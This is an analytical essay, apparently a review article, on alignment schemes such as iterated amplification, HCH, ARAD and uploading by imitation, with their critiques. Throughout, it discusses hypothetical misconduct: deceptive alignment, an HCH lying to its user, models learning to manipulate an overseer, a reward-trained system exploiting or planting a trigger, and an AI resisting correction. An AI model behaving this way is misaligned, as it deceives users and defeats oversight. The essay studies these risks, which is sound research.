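The two schemes also give the human different roles. An ARAD principal always deals with something smarter than itself, and after the first stage the principal is a successor, not the human. Iterated amplification uses the same human, or a model trained to predict her, in every round. With her helpers, she should be smarter than the model she is training. Christiano wanted to use this advantage to inspect the model's reasoning and check whether it had chosen an action for the sake of some harmful side effect. He called this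 informed oversight and considered it a hard, unsolved problem.

Christiano's main reason for hope appears in his replies to *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had objected that a system made of well-meaning parts can still do harm. Christiano argued that misalignment is caused by "specific optimization pressures in the system that create trouble", without claiming that good parts always make a good whole. An optimisation pressure is any process that searches for whatever scores best by some measure. The plan was to start with weak agents that contain no harmful pressure, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding any, and repeat.

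The planner adds little pressure when she asks a copy to estimate the cost of a tunnel. She would add much more if she had a program write a million reports on the tunnel and chose the one that a copy found most convincing. Some of those reports would be convincing because they were accurate, and others because they exploited a weakness in the reader. Christiano thought the version of HCH trained by reward was the most likely to match the ability of its underlying algorithm, and that version searches for highly rated answers this way. A reader of *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* therefore considered iterated amplification safe when each model imitates the human and her helpers, but unsafe when it optimizes for their approval. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but expected to need a learned reward for many important applications.

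Christiano conceded to Yudkowsky that aligned agents can carry out an unaligned search, in which case amplification would have gained nothing. He thought their disagreement was really about whether people can break cognitive work into parts. If they can, the tree can become more capable through ordinary human reasoning; otherwise, it may be able to progress only by running a powerful search that the copies don't understand.

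### What researchers have tested

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues show on a small scale how the loop learns. In one task, the model sees a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new place, and it has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. A short program stands in for the human. It can look up a single move, and it splits any longer problem in half. To find where an item is after 40 moves, the program asks the model where the item is after 20, then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. Another task was to find the distance between two points in a network with one-way links.

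At first the model's answers are random, but the program can work out two or three moves without its help. The model learns those answers, which lets the program solve slightly longer problems, and so on up to the longest. In a real application the human's time would be expensive, so the researchers consulted the program as little as possible. They trained a second model to predict how the program would split a question and combine the replies, and used that model to produce the rest of the training data. They consulted the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. Ordinary training, in which the model sees the correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples.

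The amplified model learned the five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. This was encouraging because its training targets kept changing and depended on its own earlier answers. But the researchers had written the splitting rules themselves and knew they were sound, and none of the tasks involved a value judgement. They acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

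Ought set out to study that question with human workers. *Factored cognition* is the idea that people can solve hard problems this way, by dividing them into small pieces of work for workers who each see little of the whole. Ought had in mind tasks such as explaining a character's motives after reading a book and deciding how to invest $100,000 for the greatest social good. Its taxonomy reviews possible designs, so it leaves open how well people would do at such tasks, but it shows how awkward a fair trial would be. If a worker's clock keeps running while she waits for replies, the entire tree of workers has only 15 minutes, but if the clock stops, she gets more time to think than the rules allow. Ought preferred to bring in a new worker after each reply, and accepted that he would know only what was in the notes.

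Ought also gave each worker a budget of further questions, which she could divide among her helpers. This keeps the tree finite, but she has to estimate how hard each part of the problem is before anyone has worked on it.

Developers now often let a language model hand parts of a task to copies of itself, which resembles the amplification step without a human coordinator. When the task is to write software, an automated test can check whether the result works. Success at such tasks supports the claim that several copies can do better than one. It is weaker evidence for HCH, which is meant for questions where the person combining the parts can only use their own judgement to decide whether an answer is good.

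### Whether hard problems split into small ones

Many kinds of thinking seem hard to divide into smaller tasks. A mathematician may need years to develop a feel for her subject, and a translator often can't explain why one phrase sounds right and another doesn't. A reader raised this objection with Christiano, asking what a tree of copies could do with ten levels if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that this was in the right range to get from no calculus to general relativity, provided the copies could use pointers, but admitted that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus.

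Such a tree would contain 1,111,111,111 copies and do about three million years of work. The difficulty is the time each copy has, not the total, because no copy studies anything for more than a day. A copy has to pass on what it learns in writing, and the next copy has to absorb that within its own day, along with everything else the question requires.

Another reader described how a tree might work on a mathematical conjecture. The copy at the top cannot prove it, but sees that it would follow from three smaller results and asks for those. A copy that cannot prove its result divides it again, and one that makes no progress reports this to the copy that asked. The tree may prove the same small result thousands of times in different branches, but in an idealised tree this waste does not matter. The description works well for a proof whose outline somebody can already see, but it does not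 explain how the top copy knows which three results to ask for, which is often the hardest part and the one that depends most on long experience.

Christiano and colleagues offered several reasons for optimism. The copies do not have to cooperate efficiently, because even if ten of them do only 10% better than one, the next model has something better to learn from. They can work one after another on problems that people cannot tackle side by side. They all want to solve the problem, so they avoid the office politics that slow down human organisations, which often outperform individuals by a wide margin even so. After learning from the humans' answers, the trained model may also treat the problem as a whole instead of splitting it as they did.

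The first reason is weaker than it looks. If the first round improved the model by 10% and each later round improved it by half as much as the one before, the model would never become much more than 20% better than it was at the start. Iterated amplification needs the gains to continue, and they will continue only if smarter copies also get better at dividing up problems. The comparison with organisations is also inconclusive. Colleagues who share a goal and trust one another still lose time finding out what the others know and working out which decision caused a failure. Copies of one person would have the same trouble, and would also share her blind spots.

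Christiano thought the answer depended partly on whether people are above a threshold of general ability. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* lists as a requirement that at least some people are above it, meaning that with enough time, memory and equally able assistants, they could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that he expected even people with only a short time each to converge on good enough answers to the questions humanity faces. He did not claim he could prove this, and proposed that he and Yudkowsky find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and run the experiment.

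Strong HCH makes the requirement more plausible, because a shared memory can preserve what earlier copies worked out, much as a library does for scientists. But it also brings back the problem of the clerks, since each copy acts on a smaller share of the stored material as it grows, and a mistake may lie in how the pieces fit together rather than in any one of them. Ought suggested letting workers call up a record of the entire tree and check it for such mistakes. It recognised that examining a huge record in 15-minute pieces might be as hard as the original problem, so the tree might already need to be good at divided reasoning before it could repair its own reasoning.

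### Whether HCH would be honest with its user

Even if the work divides well, HCH may not tell its user the truth. Critics point out that it answers as the human inside it would, so it would mislead the user if she had a good enough reason to, even when working as intended. Its supporters have often described it instead as a very capable research assistant that answers the question it receives and then stops.

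Suppose a mining company consults an HCH built from a conscientious engineer and asks for the cheapest way to store its waste. The copies find a design that is cheap and legal but will poison a river in forty years. They could explain this to the company, but if they expected it to build the design anyway, they might report that they had found nothing cheaper than the current method. The engineer might have told the same lie herself if she had known as much. The answer fits her values, but the company would have no way of knowing that it was false.

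Choosing a principal who does not deceive people helps, but her record of honesty covers only the situations she has been in. Most people have never had to choose between a lie and a disaster that only they could foresee. A tree that does the equivalent of millions of years of thinking is much more likely to discover such a choice if there is one, so her past behaviour is a poor guide to what the tree will do.

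Supporters also reply that the first such system need only be a modest assistant for alignment research. It would help people design a better one, and an engineer checking a proof has little reason to lie about it. This is reasonable for most of the work, but the system's answers might eventually determine whether somebody can build a very powerful AI. The human inside would then have strong reasons to care about the consequences, just when the user most needs the truth.

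Developers could instead instruct the human to keep to the question, whatever she thinks of it, and could reject any answer that strays. They may get the obedient assistant they wanted if she obeys sincerely, but if she only complies, she keeps her own motives and can still choose among the permitted answers to serve them. Asking for obedience also weakens the original argument for HCH, that the system is safe because it does what a good person would do. Where a good person would refuse or deceive, the developers now want the system to do something else, so they need a new reason to believe that this is safe.

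How much this matters depends on who asks the questions. An HCH built from copies of the engineer would deceive her only where she would deceive herself after thinking for much longer. She might be grateful afterwards, or she might object that she had never agreed to it. A company or government that relies on copies of somebody else has less protection, because the person copied may, on reflection, approve of a deception that the company or government would not.

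## The case for copying the principal and leaving out the advisors

HCH gets its ability from many copies of one person, each working briefly on a small question. Wyeth's later, simpler plan is to make one good copy of the principal and let it think for a long time. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* presents this plan as ARAD without its unnecessary parts. Developers still train a model to imitate the principal, but they don't build an advisor or need an advice protocol.

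When Wyeth proposed ARAD, he already thought that a perfect copy of a human researcher, run at ten times her speed, would be very promising if it stayed faithful for long enough. He added the advisor because such a copy would be faster than a person but not smarter, whereas the best ordinary AI systems might be both. The later post favors the copy even though it may fall behind in capability, because the principal doesn't have to defend herself against it as long as it wants what she wants.

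### Why a faster copy might share its original's aims

Wyeth imagines a technician scanning his brain and running a simulation of it, called an emulation or upload, much faster than the original. He would not exploit his emulation, and he does not believe it would scheme against him. Both would want to protect his family, prevent human extinction and learn whether P = NP, a famous open problem in computer science. He calls this an existence proof that a more intelligent agent can be almost perfectly aligned with a less intelligent one, and conjectures that it is essentially the only example.

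"Proof" is a strong word for a prediction about how he would feel, and Wyeth mentions cases where the prediction would fail. An emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over its original's life, which it would remember as its own. Wishes that refer to a particular person, which philosophers call indexical, also cause difficulty. A composer may want to finish her opera herself, and her emulation starts with the same wish, so each would rather write the last act than hear the other's. Wyeth thinks most people have some such wishes, and that the plan works best for those who would accept a copy's success as largely their own.

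He divides his position into four claims. Two are about whether an emulation would be aligned (sufficiency), and two are about whether anything else could be (necessity).

| Claim | Meaning | Wyeth's view |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Confident that it is true |
| Strong upload sufficiency | An emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, and can even act purely on the wishes she had before the upload | Roughly true of some people but not all |
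| Weak upload necessity | In practice it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless an emulation of her is at its core | Knows of no convincing plan that avoids one |
| Strong upload necessity | Nobody can build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation | Reasonably plausible |

Even weak sufficiency would rule out some disasters. Wyeth expects that if an emulation of an ordinary person somehow gained control of the world, it would protect the person it was copied from and try to improve her life. How it treated everyone else would depend on whom the developers had copied.

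Strong sufficiency is harder to maintain. An emulation made from a single scan would drift from its original as the two had different experiences, and it would have to keep studying her just to know what she wanted. Wyeth suspects that the emulation would usually end up caring about her only a little, or sometimes not at all. One reader said his own values had changed over ten years and expected a faster copy to diverge sooner. At a hundred times human speed, a copy would live through ten years in about five weeks. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values have changed, and that he still feels protective of his younger self. The reader replied that this endorsement means little, because the person giving it already has the new values. Wyeth's affection for his past self is some reason to think a copy would not turn on its original, but it does not show that the copy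 would keep pursuing her aims.

The claims about necessity have more obvious counterexamples, since parents care about children who are not copies of them. Wyeth thinks this is less like alignment than it appears, because parents also shape what their children value. He sees close friendship as evidence for his view, since good friends have detailed mental models of each other. He accepts that a completely selfless altruist might be a real exception, because an emulation of a like-minded friend might serve her as well as an emulation of herself.

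Wyeth also considers cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which a machine learns what a person wants by watching and working with her. The machine would not need to know trivial details such as how she flosses, but to predict her preferences across a huge variety of tasks, it might need a model of her so detailed that it amounted to an emulation. A reader objected that any powerful program with goals would build an accurate model of the people it dealt with, whether or not it was aligned. Wyeth replied that an aligned system uses the model as a central part of how it decides. This distinction is fair, but it means that developers must make sure the machine acts on the copy's preferences, as well as making the copy accurate.

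### Whether an imitator would be dangerous

Nobody can yet scan a brain this way, so the developers would have to build the copy gradually, by training a model to act as the person does. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would then accept humanity's extinction. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from a human, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how training could fail so badly.

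Cohen and Hutter reply to six such explanations. In most of them, some part of the imitator takes over the imitator's behaviour for its own purposes. In one, which they take from Yudkowsky, predicting well sometimes requires choosing what to think about next. The part of the system that makes those choices would have accurate prediction as its goal, and it might conclude that the best way to achieve that goal was to seize the world's resources first.

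They answer that this part would have to believe its choices affected the outside world. It could explain everything it had ever experienced with a much simpler belief, that its choices affect only the calculation that produces the next prediction. Engineers build computers so that a calculation in progress has no visible effect on anything else. To believe that its choices also affect the outside world, the part would need extra detail about how they do so, and nothing in its experience supports that detail. By Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, it would not take that belief seriously.

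A different worry is deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A system might contain a part with its own goal that imitates people well during training, so that training does not change it, and then pursues its goal once people rely on the system. Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples given of this involve systems trained by reward, not imitators. They also doubt that the deceptive part could survive training. To imitate well, the network must contain a component that works out what the human would do. The deceptive part's only useful job during training would be to approve that component's output every time, which takes no intelligence. Each adjustment to the network would tend to replace the deceptive part with something more useful, such as a check for unusual cases. They concede that this argument is not conclusive.

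The strangest of the six comes from Christiano, who claims only that it may be correct. A predictor that considers every possible source of its data might suspect that intelligent beings elsewhere were generating the data and planned to insert a few well-timed errors to serve their own interests. Occam's razor might seem to favour this explanation, because "beings pursuing their interests" is a short description. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would first have to choose a world worth influencing, and happen to choose ours. A shorter explanation is that the data come directly from such a world.

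These replies make a takeover by a pure imitator look unlikely, but a chain of successors weakens them in two ways. First, from the second stage onwards, the training record shows what an earlier model did in the world and what happened as a result, so a hidden part would have more reason to believe that a model's outputs have effects. Second, the basic argument relies on the demonstrator being human. In a late stage of ARAD, the demonstrator would be a successor working with an advisor, and together they might well be able to take control of the world. Imitating them faithfully would be safe only if every earlier stage had worked. The argument still holds for a plan that copies one human and stops there.

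Wyeth is less optimistic than Cohen and Hutter about ordinary methods. He suspects that imitation learning with very large neural networks is not safe by default, and claims only that there should be some safe way to do it.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed one candidate in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their guarantee allows for an environment that never resets, where a single early error may change everything that follows. Many earlier guarantees for imitation assumed that the environment could be reset after a mistake.

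Their imitator starts with a long list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight. As it watches her, it raises the weight of models that predicted her actions and lowers the rest. At each step it keeps only the most credible models. If h is everything that has happened so far, the probability that it takes action a by itself is the lowest that any kept model m assigns:

C(a | h) = min over kept models of m(a | h).

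These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability,

θ(h) = 1 − Σₐ C(a | h),

the imitator asks the demonstrator to act, and learns from what she does.

Suppose a pharmacist has to decide whether to dispense an unusually large dose. One credible model of her gives a 90% chance that she dispenses it and a 10% chance that she refuses. Another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator dispenses the dose with probability 60%, refuses with probability 10% and calls the pharmacist with probability 30%. It calls her more often when the models disagree more.

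The paper proves that these calls become rare. Writing θₜ for the chance of asking at step t and E for the average over everything that might happen, the sum

E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …]

stays below a fixed number. That number depends on how many actions are available, how strictly the imitator discards models and how much weight it gave the true model of the demonstrator at the start. If the imitator kept asking a tenth of the time for ever, each step would add 0.001 to the sum, which would eventually exceed any limit.

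The main result is about safety. If an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it remains unlikely with the imitator in her place. A simplified argument shows why. As long as the true model is among those it keeps, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Counting the times she acts for it as well, the chance of any action is at most 1 + θₜ times what it would have been with her in charge. Over T steps, an event B therefore satisfies

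P(B with the imitator) ≤ (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)…(1 + θ_T) × P(B with the demonstrator),

where each θₜ now stands for the highest chance of asking that could arise at that step. This leaves out the small chance that the imitator discards the true model, which designers can reduce by having it keep more models and ask more questions.

If the θs add up to 5, the product is at most about 148. A fatal error that the pharmacist would make once in a million such periods would then happen at most about once in 7,000. If they add up to 20, the product could be almost 500 million, and the bound would be useless for that error. The guarantee is strongest for events that the demonstrator would almost never cause, such as a deliberate attempt to take over the world, and weak for ordinary accidents.

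The imitator also needs the true model on its original list. To include a true model of a human, that list would have to be so long that no computer could work through it. The theorem shows what a safe imitator could look like, but engineers still have to find a practical one that behaves similarly.

### Why staying close to an imitation can fail

Developers usually train the imitator further with rewards, and try to keep it safe by penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell prove that this penalty can fail to control a sufficiently advanced system if the original behaviour comes from a learned prediction of a trusted person rather than from the person herself.

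Imitation can fail in situations the person has never faced, because a predictor that weighs hypotheses never rules out every odd one. Suppose the imitation pharmacist now receives a reward for sales. One hypothesis about the real pharmacist is that she behaves responsibly until a drug with a nine-letter code first appears in the catalogue, then sells as much as she can by any means. If no such drug has appeared, her past conduct is no evidence against this hypothesis.

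The usual penalty measures the distance between two patterns of behaviour in bits. If the predictor gives the odd hypothesis a weight of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, a system that acts on it incurs a total penalty of at most 30 bits, however long it continues. A developer who allowed a total penalty above 30 bits would therefore permit the whole campaign. A clever system might also add the nine-letter drug to the catalogue itself.

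Cohen and his co-authors also trained a language model with rewards and found signs that the problem matters in practice, although they considered present systems too weak to show the exact failure they predict. Their remedy is to measure the system's distance from a cautious imitator like the one in the previous paper. They describe this as changing the rule from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". As long as the imitator has kept the true model of the person, it never gives an action more probability than she would, so a system that stays close to it must also stay close to her. When the strange drug appeared, the imitator's models would disagree and it would ask for help.

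The result matters for uploading because a pure imitation may be less useful than its owner hoped, and a little further training with rewards would be an easy way to improve it. As with the cautious imitator, nobody yet knows how to compute the remedy for a large network.

### Predicting a person and being her

The arguments so far mostly assume that the training produces something like the person. Yudkowsky has argued that it may produce something quite different. He compares an imitator to an alien actress who predicts what a human character will do and has to be smarter than the character to do it well.

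The argument depends on how developers score an imitator. Suppose the pharmacist writes to a doctor about a prescription. A perfect simulation of her would almost certainly write a different letter, since she could have worded it in a vast number of ways. The developers can't tell from a single sample how likely her actual letter was, so they have the imitator assign a probability to it. A simulation could work that out only by running many times and counting the results. Predicting one word at a time makes this easier, but the imitator still has to average over everything she might have been thinking. Training therefore requires more than simulating the pharmacist, and it may produce an intelligence greater than hers that works in some other way. That intelligence could predict her very well during training and still behave quite unlike her in a new situation.

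Wyeth accepts this reasoning, though he adds that such an intelligence might not form any long-term aims beyond prediction. His solution relies on an exception to it. If an agent's next action is fully determined, predicting it takes no more work than simulating the agent once. He would therefore give the imitator detailed recordings of the person's brain activity and other bodily measurements, which should leave it much less to guess.

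If the recordings came from the moment of action, the imitator could read off a decision the pharmacist had already made, and it would learn nothing about how she reached it. Wyeth therefore proposes to gradually lengthen the delay between recording and action during training. It might start at a fraction of a second, then grow to several seconds, then to minutes. The imitator would have to work out how her thinking continued during the delay, and he hopes that simulating her would be the easiest way to do so.

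He would also start with an untrained network. Starting with a large language model would give the imitator far more knowledge than the person has. An imitator trained from scratch would probably not begin much smarter than the person, so the developers should be able to try again if an attempt failed.

The biggest obstacle, according to Wyeth, is that outside events during the gap can affect what the pharmacist does. If her phone rings, her brain activity from before the call cannot reveal her next action. The imitator would have to predict the call and some of the outside world too, which again rewards an intelligence broader than hers. To avoid this, training would need a carefully built environment where the imitator's data already include everything outside her that affects her actions. Wyeth does not know how difficult that would be. A sealed room might work, but people behave in fewer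 ways there, and the copy would have to act outside it. As the data get older, her actions also depend more on chance events inside her own head, so the exception that makes the method work applies less and less as training proceeds.

A reader of Wyeth's post suggested letting an AI learn about the whole world first and then extracting the part of its knowledge that represents the person. This would make it easier to update the copy as the person changed. Wyeth thought this was technically harder than pure imitation, but said something similar might be necessary later, when the copy had to learn from the person while working in the world.

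Cruder attempts to copy particular people already exist. One group gives a language model a very long written description of someone, which its members call sideloading. One member reported surprisingly good results for the resources involved, and has published his own file so that others can run experiments. Wyeth warned that retraining an existing language model is unlikely to produce a copy that behaves like the person in new situations, and that a long description is even less likely to. The group's report is only an impression. A better test would compare the copy's choices with the person's in situations the file doesn't describe.

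### Whether a copy could learn as a person does

A copy that was faithful on its first day might still fail to develop as the original would. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pressed this objection in a long exchange with Wyeth about ARAD. He agreed that imitation could capture a snapshot of a person very well, but argued that it couldn't capture how she figures things out over weeks and months. A language model trained only to predict text is strong on subjects people already understand, but it doesn't keep changing its weights, the stored numbers that hold what it has learned, as it works on a new problem. Byrnes therefore thought that replacing a human researcher with such a copy would be a huge step backwards.

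Wyeth accepted that existing methods were not faithful enough. But he argued that because people learn, a good enough imitation of a person would learn too. He was mainly worried about AI systems that could cope with unfamiliar situations, and if engineers built those, he saw no reason for imitation to lag far behind. Byrnes replied that the dangerous systems might not use imitation at all. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, also learns from games against itself, so it would work just as well if no human had ever played Go. Nobody could train a Go program by imitation in that case.

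Byrnes proposed a chess test to make the disagreement precise. Developers train AlphaZero from scratch until it reaches an Elo rating of 2,500, the level of a human grandmaster, and record its play at every stage of its improvement. They train an ordinary neural network on this record, then freeze the network's weights. The test is whether the network can continue the improvement by itself, without practice games, and reach 3,500. A player with that rating would expect to score more than 99% of the points against one rated 2,500.

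No one disputes that a network can copy a fixed level of play. A network with 270 million parameters, trained to predict how a leading chess engine values each move, has reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans without searching ahead. Byrnes readily agreed that a snapshot of AlphaZero would be easy to copy, but he asked whether a network could copy the process by which a player improves from 2,500 to 3,500, which he considered similar to a person moving from confusion to expertise in a new field.

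Wyeth at first called the claim "certainly false", and Byrnes was glad that they agreed. But Wyeth had been thinking of existing systems. He said a future imitator would pass if it could use the same chess simulator as AlphaZero and play about as many games, though it would not need to follow AlphaZero's training procedure. Byrnes had set a much harder test, which allowed no games at all. They therefore agreed about present networks with frozen weights but still disagreed about what imitation might eventually achieve.

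Another participant said a language model could write out Go positions as text, look ahead from them and improve its own estimates. Byrnes had no objection, because this model also updated its weights. He argued that something has to update them, and that whatever does so may change the system's goals. For example, if developers train a program to play Pac-Man by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts, and then let it improve by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind. Cohen and Hutter's argument would no longer cover a copy of a person that learned through an added method like this.

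Wyeth said he wanted a system trained solely by imitation, without any such addition. He wanted better methods to let it imitate a person faithfully for longer, including how she learns.

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) sets out the objection in full. Byrnes concedes that an imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible learning process and find the right one. But real imitators are usually transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. After training, a transformer has to reproduce with fixed weights what the original learner achieved by changing its own weights over millions of steps. A model might imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Byrnes does not believe it could imitate how Joe learns during that month in a way that would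 also work for Joe spending years building an entirely new subject.

In the discussion of the post, Byrnes offered a thought experiment in which developers remove every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data and then give the model a textbook on the subject. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the book. Each time the model produces a word, it rereads the book with the same weights, and it has a limited number of steps to get from what it already knows to ideas that build on one another. By contrast, a student's brain changes as she studies, so a page that baffled her in the first week makes sense in the tenth.

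One critic agreed that current models would fail, but thought future ones might succeed by writing themselves explanations in terms they already understood, then building on these one at a time. Byrnes answered that such notes would just be a longer textbook. Nobody had run the experiment, so both were extrapolating from what models do on easier material. Another reader thought the limit came from the transformer's design, not from imitation. If so, the objection is weaker against Wyeth's plan, which does not depend on transformers.

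A reader also pointed to experiments in which networks trained on records of another program's learning seemed to learn new tasks themselves. In one, the imitator's score rose much faster than the original program's. Byrnes asked whether the imitator ever did better than the best play in its training data. If it hadn't, it might only have learned the winning strategy, much as someone who watches a friend beat a difficult video game can then beat it in a few tries. The reader conceded that he had misread the graph, which could not settle the question. Byrnes suggested ending the record before the original program had finished improving and seeing whether the imitator kept improving, which would be a small, inexpensive version of the AlphaZero test.

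In a later exchange, Wyeth thought he agreed that a model could not learn enough merely by reading more text with its weights fixed, though he leaned towards expecting that modest changes, such as periodically retraining the model on its own reasoning, would be enough. He also accepted that an imitator would need to start with a powerful method of continual learning, which imitation could then adjust until it matched how a particular person learns. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if the developers had a family of learning methods that included the human one, but he has doubts about the search for it. According to his post, even ambitious searches over learning methods choose among options that about 100 bits can describe, far less information than the code of a single learning algorithm contains.

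Byrnes then asked why anyone who had such a copy would still want a chain of advisors. The developers could run a million copies at a hundred times human speed to work on alignment, and each would do more than eight years of research in a month. Wyeth replied that it might be hard to imitate a person faithfully for a thousand years, and that nobody knows what the right behaviour would be, since no human has lived that long. He thought many copies working for shorter periods would be powerful but probably much less capable than other systems of the same cost. He also wanted a way to eventually go beyond human ability in kind as well as speed.

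In the uploading post, he hopes that faster copies would be enough if governments or companies paused more dangerous kinds of AI development. Without a pause, the copies would have to make themselves more intelligent while keeping their values, which he expects to be very hard.

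## The case that the process cannot be trusted to end well

Every version of the chain relies on good behaviour carrying over from one stage to the next. Critics made their main arguments against this assumption years before ARAD, while discussing iterated amplification, but most of the arguments apply to any process that makes an agent more capable in steps.

### Agents that behave well because they are weak

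An agent may behave well only because it can't do much damage. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) argues that agents are aligned only for certain tasks and up to a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. If it could, it might do harm. He notes that even people are not always aligned with themselves, because in many circumstances others can get them to act against their own interests.

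Write Tₙ for the tasks that model Xₙ takes on and Oₙ for the options it can choose from. Armstrong agrees that developers could probably find a process for which this holds:

if Xₙ is aligned on Tₙ using Oₙ, then Xₙ₊₁ is aligned on Tₙ using Oₙ.

But we build stronger models to give them harder tasks and more options. The chain requires Xₙ₊₁ to be aligned on Tₙ₊₁ using Oₙ₊₁, which does not follow. One reader imagined an AI that starts on one watt of power and uses ten times as much after each stage. Nobody testing the first few models would object, but after ten stages the AI would need 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

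Armstrong also thinks that checking each model could make matters worse. Suppose a newspaper editor asks several copies of the current model for a plan and stops as soon as she sees one she likes. The next model learns from the plans she accepted, so it learns to produce plans that she will accept quickly. After a few rounds, the latest model might be extremely good at manipulating her. If she tries to screen out dishonest models, she favours the ones that look most honest, and dishonest models may be better at looking honest than honest ones are. Training purely by imitation does not remove this pressure, because her choices have already shaped what the next model imitates.

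The editor could cause the problem herself despite good intentions. If she distrusts the people who will make decisions at later stages, she might use her helpers to manipulate them in what she considers the right direction. Her successor would then learn to manipulate people too. Armstrong concludes that without a clear description of where the process should end, its steps amount to "a random walk in the space of minds".

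In a later discussion with Armstrong, Christiano answered that he means more by alignment than acting well. An aligned agent also judges the next agent's decisions in a way that keeps that agent aligned in the same sense. Mathematicians often fix a failed induction this way, by proving a stronger statement that does carry forward. Armstrong accepted that the induction then works, but found it far less intuitive. The hard part becomes the first step, where a human has to make sure that the first model is aligned, that any stronger model it approves will be aligned, and so on up the chain.

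Christiano hopes to pass on *corrigibility*, a disposition to help the user and keep her in control. A commenter on Armstrong's essay said this property might survive small errors, because an AI with slightly wrong values has a reason to stop its user from correcting them, while it would presumably take a larger error to make a corrigible AI resist her. The commenter added that this advantage "may well be a mirage". Armstrong had repeatedly tried to make a strong form of corrigibility work and had failed for reasons that seemed fundamental.

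They disagree about whether any property is simple enough for a human to establish at the start and strong enough to keep a very capable system safe. Armstrong expected most candidates to fail in one of three ways. The property might not carry over from one model to the next, it might be too narrow to guarantee a good outcome, or it might already contain a full description of good values, in which case the chain adds nothing. A reader replied that this makes sense if each model maximises some simple measure, but that a model that treated people's wishes as uncertain, and kept asking about them, might stay safe for many stages while it learned. This is a gap in Armstrong's argument, and to fill it someone would have to show that a model keeps deferring to its user even when it can predict her answers better than she can.

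Armstrong's objection is weakest against a short chain. He wrote that he would have judged the scheme very differently if its supporters had presented it as a way to make people moderately more capable, over perhaps ten stages, so that they could solve alignment themselves. Some of the end points Wyeth and Demski describe are close to this.

### Good people in a system nobody understands

Yudkowsky's first argument in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man in a room knows no Chinese but produces fluent replies by following written rules for handling Chinese symbols. Searle concluded that nothing in the room understood Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole could understand it even though the man does not, and he finds this worrying. If the room orders dinner, the man's taste in food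 has no effect on the order. The copies in Hubinger's proofs also follow steps they don't understand, so their good character would make just as little difference to the result.

As a test, he proposed copies of a person who knows only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stops. He asked how a long series of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no everyday metaphor to explain it. The only way he could see was for the copies to run a program that understood calculus, though none of them did. They could not then tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

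One participant in the discussion thought that 100,000 scientists working one after another, for a week each, could probably match one scientist working for a year on the problem of uploading a human mind. He was much more doubtful about scientists who had ten minutes each. A newcomer with a week can learn what her predecessors found and add to it, but with ten minutes she can only pass on pieces of reasoning that she doesn't understand.

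Christiano's answer was his plan to combine the agents without adding harmful optimisation pressure. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* gives this some support, since an imitator usually comes no closer to cheating than fitting its examples too closely, which is fairly harmless. The imitator might still develop a goal of its own, though. And any ability beyond the human level has to come from how the copies work together, so somebody would have to understand their combined work well enough to know that it contained no harmful search. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone in such a system could do this.

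### How quickly a small flaw becomes dangerous

Yudkowsky found one part of Christiano's approach exciting. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as she is, which avoids a problem Yudkowsky calls "X-and-only-X". Suppose developers reward an AI for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to find out whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. The trustworthy person would have written only the solver, so her exact copy would too.

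How much protection an inexact copy gives depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would still trust a copy of Christiano that was identical except for being five IQ points less intelligent. He would not trust a copy whose only qualification was that people couldn't tell it from a human, because it could do anything they couldn't detect. Developers who test a copy by watching its behaviour are likely to get something closer to the second kind.

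A low error rate can be misleading. If a copy of an accountant gets one digit in 10,000 wrong at random, most of the errors will be trivial or easy to spot. An intelligent system with its own aims could make errors at the same rate but choose which digit to get wrong, so that a payment goes to a different account.

Yudkowsky's view that an imitator must be smarter than whoever it imitates also raises a problem of timing. He expected that a system that could imitate people almost perfectly would already be a dangerous superintelligence, and developers would need one before they could complete the first stage. Byrnes worries instead that imitation would produce a system too limited to learn as a person does.

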